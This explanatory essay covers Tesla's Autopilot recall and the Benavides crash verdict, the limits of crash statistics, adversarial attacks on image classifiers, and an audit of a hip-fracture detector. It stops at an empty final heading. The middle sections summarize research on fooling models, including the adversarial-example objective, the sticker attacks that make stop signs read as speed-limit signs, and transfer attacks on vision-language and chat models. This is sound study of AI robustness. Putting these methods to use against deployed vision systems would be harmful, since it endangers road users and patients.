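On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 of its cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot. The recall's software update added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, and when the car was off controlled-access highways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*. These measures were meant to make drivers watch the road rather than to help the software detect parked fire trucks.

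By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But NHTSA doubted the remedy almost from the start, and opened a recall query in April 2024 after identifying 20 crashes that followed the update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when the agency's testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

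The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may still have helped. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in its three groups, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall is a much lower rate, but the cars received the update at different times and some reports arrive late, so the improvement could be large or nonexistent.

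The query still appears to be open. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that NHTSA has begun a more advanced stage, covering 3.2 million vehicles, of a separate investigation into how Tesla's newer software handles poor visibility.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the night of April 25, 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in a 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road that ends at a T-intersection. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

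McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive after repeated warnings. He often got around this by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again, which took two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

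The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not brake or sound an alarm. Tesla (2025) said in a motion after the trial that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect data and could not control the car. It argued that emergency braking at the time responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because braking for other objects would have caused too many false alarms.

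### What the plaintiffs said was defective

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. The claims of design defect and failure to warn remained. Florida law recognizes both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test for design defects. The plaintiffs offered three theories.

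The first was that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a restriction known as geofencing. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it anyway. Cadillac already geofenced its Super Cruise system. Tesla replied that, of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only the Cadillac was geofenced, and that Cadillac needed the restriction because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

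The second was that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly. Alan Moore, an engineer and one of the plaintiffs' experts, proposed suspending Autopilot for a week after a strikeout. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether McGee's Autopilot would have been suspended that day, since the threat of suspension might have changed his earlier behavior. Judge Bloom found this persuasive but still let the jury hear Moore, partly because either a suspension or a change in McGee's behavior could have prevented the crash. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a similar policy.

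The third and weakest theory was that the car should have braked or sounded a warning when it detected the Tahoe. Tesla's expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 at night, and Tesla said that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disputed whether that had disabled the automatic braking. The monitoring theory is much stronger, because Tesla's logs showed that McGee kept misusing the system, and a longer suspension would not have made any car brake unnecessarily for a road sign.

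Tesla cited the warnings in its manual and in a message that appeared each time a driver turned on Autosteer. About a minute before the crash, the car had also displayed a notice that its cruise control would not brake while McGee pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing and the name "Autopilot" outweighed such messages. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for the driving but had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

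### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

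The victims were bystanders, which mattered for Tesla's liability. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' drivers, and a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. Tesla can therefore owe a driver nothing for a defect that would cost it a great deal if a bystander were hurt.

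In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

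Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Settlements end cases without a ruling on whether the design was defective, so *Benavides* may remain an unusually detailed examination of Autopilot in court.

### What the jury could decide about average safety

Cases of Note's *Tesla must pay $242.6 million in damages* (2025) quotes the jury's finding that Tesla had sold a vehicle "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage". The finding concerns one design and one crash, and the jury did not have to decide whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. The plaintiffs compared Autopilot with a more restrictive version of Autopilot, not with a car that had no driver assistance.

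Average safety was still relevant to the geofencing theory. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs had never shown that geofencing would make driving safer overall, and that limiting where people could use Autopilot would remove a safety benefit. The argument is fair in principle, but it holds only if Autopilot is safer than unaided driving on roads like Card Sound Road, where Tesla's own manual advised against using Autosteer. A good average over mostly highway miles would not establish that Autopilot is safer on those roads.

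Claims about average safety also came up in the case as a possible reason why drivers trusted the car too much. Musk had said in 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and the jury heard expert testimony about Tesla's use of statistics. A company that advertises an excellent average record may lead customers to expect the car to stop for a parked SUV. The connection to McGee is weak, though, because he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

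### Was Autopilot safer on average?

Tesla has published for years the number of miles its cars travel per crash. The figure for cars on Autopilot has been much higher than for Teslas driven without it, and several times the national average. These numbers do not show that Autopilot makes driving safer.

The most important problem with comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot is that people mainly use it on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose Autopilot made no difference to safety, and Teslas crashed once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles were on highways, cars on Autopilot would go about 3.1 million miles between crashes and the others about 1.3 million, which would make Autopilot look more than twice as safe.

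Comparisons with the national average have other problems. Teslas are newer than most cars on the road, and their owners differ from other drivers in age and income. Tesla also typically counts only crashes in which an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered device deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police, so comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make an average fleet look more than five times safer than it was.

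Tesla's count of Autopilot crashes is incomplete, because a car cannot send crash data if it has no cellular signal or the impact breaks its antenna. NHTSA found crashes that Tesla's system had missed, and concluded that the true crash rate is uncertain.

The figures also measure the driver and Autopilot together. If Autopilot steers toward a barrier and the driver pulls the car back, the trip counts as safe Autopilot miles. A high number of miles per crash could mean that the software is good or that most drivers are good at catching its mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform without a driver. Waymo's crash rates do not have this problem because its cars are driverless.

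None of this shows that Autopilot made driving more dangerous. NHTSA's count of 956 crashes has no matching count of miles driven. Tesla also learns of crashes automatically, while most of its competitors wait for customers to report them, so comparing raw counts would be unfair to Tesla, and NHTSA did not rely on such a comparison. A better study would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with and without access to Autopilot. It should compare access rather than use because drivers may use Autopilot on the easiest stretches and may carry the habit of looking away into the rest of their driving.

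### When the average claim is unproven

No reliable estimate exists of how many lives Autopilot has saved, so the fatal crashes that NHTSA documented cannot be weighed against that number. Because it is unclear whether Autopilot is safer than people on average, there may be no choice to make between better average safety and fewer failures that people would avoid.

The lack of proof about Autopilot's net effect on deaths matters most in deciding whether to allow it on the road. Tesla cannot justify keeping it there by pointing to a proven reduction in deaths, as a company with a record like Waymo's could at least try to do. But regulators had no proof of a net increase either, so the lack of a proven reduction does not mean they should have banned it. Requiring better driver monitoring was a reasonable middle course, provided that the monitoring works. Decisions about repairs and compensation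 depend much less on average safety. NHTSA found a defect and the jury awarded damages without establishing Autopilot's crash rate.

The doubt also weakens the main policy argument against the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, warns that such awards will lead manufacturers to abandon technologies that would have saved countless lives. But if Autopilot does not reduce deaths, abandoning it would not increase them. The warning is more persuasive about automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is close and leaves drivers doing the work that keeps them attentive. A manufacturer that feared a lawsuit every time the system failed to brake for a parked car might make it too sensitive or leave it out.

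A verdict based on weak monitoring would have better effects, because a manufacturer could respond by suspending careless drivers and keep every safety feature. The jury's finding of "a defect" does not show which theory persuaded the jurors. Tesla argued after the verdict that it should get a new trial if the evidence for any one theory was legally insufficient, so the appeals court may have to judge the braking and monitoring theories separately.

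## Altered stop signs and other images that only machines misread

Teslas without radar depend on software that recognizes obstacles in camera images. Such software can score higher than people on a standard test and still misread images that people would not. In the best-known example, an image-recognition model classified a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign.

### How a model can beat people on a test and still misread a stop sign

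An *image classifier* is a model that assigns a label to a picture. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, usually three for each pixel, so even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's labels with the correct ones and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. Nothing in this process makes the model use the features people use. If fine texture predicts the label as well as shape does, the model may come to depend on texture.

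Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, pictures they kept out of training. These usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so the same features work on both. Suppose nearly all the stop signs in both sets are clean. A model that relied on an unbroken patch of red would do very well on the test, but a few white stickers could make it misread a sign that people would still recognize by its shape and the word on it.

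The most intuitive explanation for machines' strange errors is that networks pick up highly predictive features that are brittle and make no sense to people. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes this view and adds that researchers have not reached a consensus.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it while a person still reads it correctly. If x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the model and L a measure of the model's error, the attacker looks for a change r that does the following:

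maximize L(f(x + r), y), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The expression ‖r‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that people still see the same thing.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples." They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They altered a varied set of photographs so slightly that the changes were hard to see, and the network labeled every one an ostrich. Some altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. In tests with handwritten digits, the share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

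Random noise about 16 times as strong as the deliberate changes made the digits hardly readable to people, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The deliberate changes reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the problem mainly to the linear way in which networks combine their inputs. In the simplest linear model, the score for a label is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the picture. An attacker who knows the weights can change each number slightly in whichever direction lowers the score, and these effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. If a picture has n numbers with weights of equal size, the deliberate change moves the score about √n times as far as a typical random change of the same size, or about 388 times as far for 150,528 numbers.

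An attack's success rate is a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The attacker searches an enormous number of possible changes for the worst one, and dirt or bad weather is very unlikely to produce that change by chance.

### The stop-sign experiments

Fooling a classifier with an altered object is harder than with an altered picture file, because a camera sees the object from many distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built two road-sign classifiers and tried to fool them by altering a real stop sign. They computed a pattern designed to work across many photographs of the sign, restricted it to a few small areas, and applied it to the sign as printed black and white stickers.

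They first photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Then they drove toward it at up to 20 mph, filming with a smartphone mounted on the car, and classified every tenth frame of the video.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stickered sign read as a speed limit, fixed positions | Stickered sign read as a speed limit, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
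| German signs, with American stop signs added | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

Without the stickers, the first classifier read the same sign correctly in every image. Another set of stickers, made to look like graffiti, caused it to misread the sign from two thirds of the positions.

The experiment favored the attackers because they had full access to the models and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images that the models read as the intended speed limit fell to 70% and 60%, although the models still misread the sign in some way at least 90% of the time. A car also has to find the sign in the scene first, using software called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported fooling a detector with an improved version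 of their method. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign reader.

### What happens with commercial cars and newer models

Most commercial cars seem harder to fool than the early experiments suggested. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They tested 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, three times each. The attacks worked every time in two combinations, both involving the same car's stop-sign reader, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar sign-recognition models.

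The researchers suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four models kept it in memory until they had passed its location, even if the researchers hid the sign for a minute. To make such a car miss a stop sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An attack that worked 85% of the time at each of ten independent moments would work at all ten only about 20% of the time. Memory can also prolong a mistake, because a car that detects a nonexistent sign for a moment will keep that in memory too.

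Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the car that the stickers fooled had this kind of memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. The tests also took place only on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, and they covered features that display signs to human drivers, not robotaxis.

Some researchers now build driving systems around vision-language models, which interpret images and describe them in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tests three such systems in a simulator. In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a printed pattern on a nearby bus shelter was meant to make the system recommend accelerating or keeping its speed. Patterns designed for one system kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness on the others, which suggests that an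 attacker might not need to know which model a car uses. These were research systems with a single camera, so a robotaxi with lasers and radar might not behave the same way.

Altered images can still fool general-purpose models, too. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with techniques known for about a decade. Their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across two kinds of attack and six models. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% against five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best earlier method reached about 45% on the same images. Both teams altered image files, which is much easier than altering physical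 objects on a street.

### Equally accurate, but wrong about different images

Machines also err differently from people when nobody is attacking them. Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring *error consistency*, the degree to which two observers get the same images wrong. Two very accurate observers will agree on most images simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

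κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. A κ (kappa) of 1 means the observers make errors on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a machine each classify 100 images and each get 10 wrong. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Both are 90% accurate in every row below, but κ depends on how many errors they share.

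| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |

A machine that is more accurate than people overall can still misread images that people get right. If people get 10% of images wrong, a machine gets 4% wrong, and κ is zero, meaning their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, then the machine is wrong where a person is right on 3.6% of all images. That is nine tenths of the machine's errors.

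Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They measured whether two observers made mistakes on the same images using κ, which is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce given their accuracy and 1 when they get exactly the same images wrong. The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.068.

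The networks, however, agreed with one another even more than people did. Two networks with quite different designs reached a κ of 0.793 in one comparison. This makes a second network less useful for catching the first one's errors. It also suggests that cars from competing manufacturers could share some failures.

Newer models are more accurate, and a few of them make errors much like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people at identifying 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people in their errors as people were with one another.

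| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 (average pair) |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

With only 80 images, small differences between models mean little. People also varied widely, with κ between pairs of people ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Still, the results show that machines can make errors similar to people's, and that greater accuracy does not reliably make their errors more similar.

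Distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast are closer than silhouettes to what a car's camera encounters. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how people and models handled images distorted in these ways. The models typically beat people on clear images, but none agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. People's accuracy also varied less from one kind of distortion to another. The models were mostly older research networks, which may explain why none matched people as well as the best commercial models did on silhouettes. *LAION-C* (2025), which also tested distorted images, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

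These figures need careful interpretation because κ depends partly on accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency reported by Geirhos and colleagues to the gap in accuracy between people and networks. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ necessarily approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a machine gets one image in 100 wrong, people get 10 wrong, and the machine's single error is among those 10. Its κ is only 0.17, even though it never fails where people succeed. For a very safe system, it would be more useful to count its errors on images that almost everybody gets right, which κ does not single out.

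### People can be fooled too

The difference between human and machine vision is smaller than the stop-sign experiments suggest. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) selected altered images that fooled many models and found that the alterations also influenced how people classified the images when they saw them briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also found effects on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. One reason may be that some alterations contain traces of real objects. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations computed for several networks produced shapes that people could recognize as a frog.

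Researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines read these images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict which label a machine will give to an image designed to fool it. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reports that agreement between people and machines was weak, and fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for superficial cues such as color and for the choice of labels. Someone who can predict a machine's label would not necessarily make the same mistake, and none of this work suggests that a driver with a few seconds to look would mistake a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign.

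People also make visual errors that a machine might not. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. A driver can look straight at a motorcycle and fail to notice it. If machines had been driving for a century and people had only just started, these errors might seem as bizarre as a machine misreading a stop sign does now.

The comparison is fair, but the machines' errors can still do harm. Engineers designed roads for human eyes, with large letters, bright colors and warnings well ahead of a hazard, and other road users have learned roughly what drivers miss. Cyclists wear bright clothing because they know drivers overlook them, but they can't take similar precautions against errors that nobody can predict by looking.

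### Is a failure under tampering a defect?

A manufacturer could argue that using stickers to fool its software is no different from taking down a stop sign. When drivers fail to stop because someone removed the sign, people blame whoever removed it, not the drivers' eyesight.

This argument has some merit, because someone else has deliberately created the danger, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples have mostly remained a theoretical curiosity, partly because attackers usually have simpler methods. But residents and road crews can see that a sign is missing and replace it, whereas a stickered sign looks usable to them, so often only the manufacturer can prevent the failure.

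In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate and address such tricks is as irresponsible as having inadequate security in general. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on the stop-sign experiments. Their argument is convincing for known tricks that a manufacturer can block cheaply, but less so as a demand that no trick should ever work, because the robustness of machine vision is, according to Zhang and colleagues, a "largely unsolved" problem.

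The risk-utility test is a sensible way to decide whether the lack of a safeguard against such images is a defect. One safeguard is to train the model on altered images, but this often reduces its accuracy on ordinary ones. If such training caused more deaths than it prevented, leaving it out would not be a defect. A model that detected stop signs too readily would also raise false alarms, the same problem as with Autopilot's radar. Another safeguard is to store the locations of stop signs on a map and have the car slow down wherever the camera's reading doesn't match the map. This would also help when snow or branches hide a sign. A company that already had such a map and did not use it for this purpose would struggle to defend that choice.

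The case for calling a car defective is much stronger if it runs a stop sign because of ordinary graffiti than if it fails only when an expert has designed the stickers. Signs fade, collect snow and get covered in graffiti, and manufacturers know this before they sell any cars. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti because people are used to ignoring it. Their results do not show that ordinary graffiti would fool a car, but a manufacturer can find out fairly cheaply by photographing damaged signs and checking whether its software reads them. Towns could reduce the problem by cleaning every sign, but that would cost much more, and the weakness is in someone else's software.

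The person who placed the stickers should pay for the harm, but the victim may never find out who that was. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. There can be strong reasons to repair a system before anyone attacks it. Once Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer of the vulnerable car what they had found, the company knew that others could reproduce the failure with printed stickers.

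Rare vandalism is a weak reason to keep a safer technology off the road. But a good crash record is less reassuring about attacks than about ordinary driving. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without a crash caused by an attack simply because nobody had tried one. Attacks can also become more common because cars are vulnerable to them, unlike hazards such as snow. A trick that works on one car may work on every car running the same software, and people can share it.

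## A hip-fracture detector tested against radiologists

Hospitals also use image classifiers to look for disease and injury on scans. Researchers can study their errors closely because later scans or surgery often reveal whether a patient had the condition. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested a system that looks for broken hips on X-rays. It was more accurate than five radiologists, but it missed one fracture so obvious that the researchers called the mistake an "inhuman error".

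### The comparison with radiologists

The system scores each hip X-ray from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a fracture is more likely. The researchers trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. For the comparison, they randomly chose 200 broken and 200 unbroken hips from other emergency patients at the same hospital. They had confirmed which hips were broken using X-ray reports, surgical records, later scans and at least six months of follow-up.

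*Sensitivity* is the share of broken hips that a reader finds, and *specificity* is the share of unbroken hips that the reader clears. For the system, both depend on the score at which it reports a fracture, which the researchers had set at 0.62. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen broken hip scores higher than a randomly chosen unbroken one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It does not depend on where the threshold is set.

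| Measure | System | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.969 (all five together) |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 94.5% (best result) |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 97.5% (best result) |

The system found two more of the 200 fractures than the best radiologist did. The scoring also favored the system. Radiologists could answer that a hip was definitely broken, likely broken, likely not broken or not broken, and the researchers counted only "definitely" as finding a fracture because they wanted to know whether the system could spare patients further scans. When they also counted "likely" fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, which closed almost two thirds of the gap with the system. The radiologists also worked without the notes that normally come with an X-ray. Even so, the system did at least as well as experienced specialists.

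The researchers then tested the system, without retraining it, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was 0.980, almost as high as in Adelaide, but sensitivity fell to 75%, so the system missed 10 of 40 broken hips. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores drop, broken hips still rank above unbroken ones, but more of them fall below the threshold of 0.62. A hospital that relied on the AUC alone would therefore have had no warning of the fall in sensitivity. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes a draft of the study, could not explain the shift in scores.

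### The system's ten errors

In the Adelaide comparison, the system missed nine fractures and reported one that did not exist. A radiologist on the team reviewed all ten errors for patterns.

Three of the errors came from a group of six hips with severe deformities or the abnormal bone texture that Paget's disease causes. The system missed two fractures in this group and wrongly reported one, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. A companion paper, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), gives the two missed fractures as examples of "extremely obvious" ones.

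The "inhuman error" was a different miss, a fracture whose broken pieces had moved far out of place. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the system suggest a possible reason. The system seemed to rely heavily on a smooth curve along the inner side of the hip, which doctors also use, and in this patient the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve. The outer edge of the bone was clearly broken, but the maps rarely highlighted that area in any patient. The researchers caution that they cannot establish the cause from one error.

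According to the researchers, three of the nine missed fractures would have been obvious to a clinician, but the people who made that judgement already knew the answers. A stronger test would be to check whether all five radiologists found these three fractures when they read the X-rays without knowing the answers.

The finding about abnormal bone is also uncertain, because with three errors in six cases the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The researchers present the audit as a search for possible weaknesses rather than a measurement. They could have searched further, since they reviewed only ten errors, and the system's sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 99.1% imply about 70 on the full set of 4,577 hips from which they drew the 400.

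The researchers also compared the system with the radiologists on fractures of different severity.

| Fractures | Number | System's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mildly displaced | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderately displaced | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Subtle fractures were the only type on which the system did worse than the radiologists, and there were only nine of them. These fractures are hard for people too, so a person might also miss one. Both the system and the radiologists did somewhat worse with patients over 80. The researchers could not check for differences by race or ethnicity because they had no data on either.

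The table doesn't show that the system missed a badly displaced fracture. A broken hip that scores 0.5 ranks above nearly every unbroken hip and barely affects the AUC, but it falls below the threshold of 0.62, so the system reports no fracture. Oddly, the radiologists' lowest figure was for severely displaced fractures. This may partly result from estimating a curve from five people's answers, but it is also a reason not to assume that people always get easy cases right.

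### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose 1,000 people have broken hips, and 30 of them also have a rare bone disease that makes a missed fracture especially dangerous.

| Fractures found | Radiologists | System |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bone (970 fractures) | 912 (94.0%) | 950 (97.9%) |
| Diseased bone (30 fractures) | 28 (93.3%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Total (1,000 fractures) | 940 (94.0%) | 962 (96.2%) |

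The system finds 22 more fractures than the radiologists, although it misses 18 of the 30 in diseased bone. Even if it missed all 30, its overall sensitivity would be 95%, still higher than theirs. Compared with the radiologists, it misses 38 fewer fractures in ordinary bone but 16 more in diseased bone, so it does more harm to patients overall if a miss in diseased bone is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as one in ordinary bone.

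*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, but 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test came with a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model performed worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis was more dangerous because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

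Checking each group separately solves the problem if someone thinks of the right groups. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* covers three commercial products and 3,013 injured children. Sensitivity ranged from 88% to 95% for lower legs and forearms, but from 73% to 92% for elbows. A hospital can easily act on this difference because staff know which body part they are X-raying.

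Other groups are harder to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a system fails do not always match the information developers have about patients. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) sorted chest X-rays into groups by their balance of coarse and fine detail. A model's accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation, so a radiologist reviewing the model's errors might never notice the pattern.

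### Auditing a medical system

Liu and colleagues describe how a developer or hospital can look for such weaknesses before patients are harmed. Auditors first write down what the system is for, who will use it, and what could go wrong. They then score each risk for severity and frequency. In the hip audit, both scores ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could cause injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The combined score only helps auditors decide which risks to address first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

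Next, the auditors collect test results and look for features that several of the system's errors share. If they suspect a pattern, they label every case of that kind, including those the system got right, because they cannot calculate an error rate from the errors alone. The hip researchers found the six abnormal hips this way. The auditors also test groups that doctors consider important, and may alter images to see what makes the system fail.

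The last step is to decide what to do about the failures. A developer can retrain the system on more examples of the difficult cases, change its threshold, or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually cannot change the software, but it can have doctors check the results, stop using the system for some patients, or stop using it altogether. It can also set a minimum performance level in advance and withdraw the system if it falls short.

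The hip detector could not read hips with metal implants. The researchers had removed these from their Adelaide data, where they made up 27% of the hip images, so the accuracy figures do not apply to patients with implants. For deformed hips, the audit recommended monitoring and possibly excluding them as well. Excluding patients works only if staff can recognize them before the system reads the scan. Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusion could create a two-tier service, in which the excluded patients get worse care.

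### Why a second reader can catch inhuman failures

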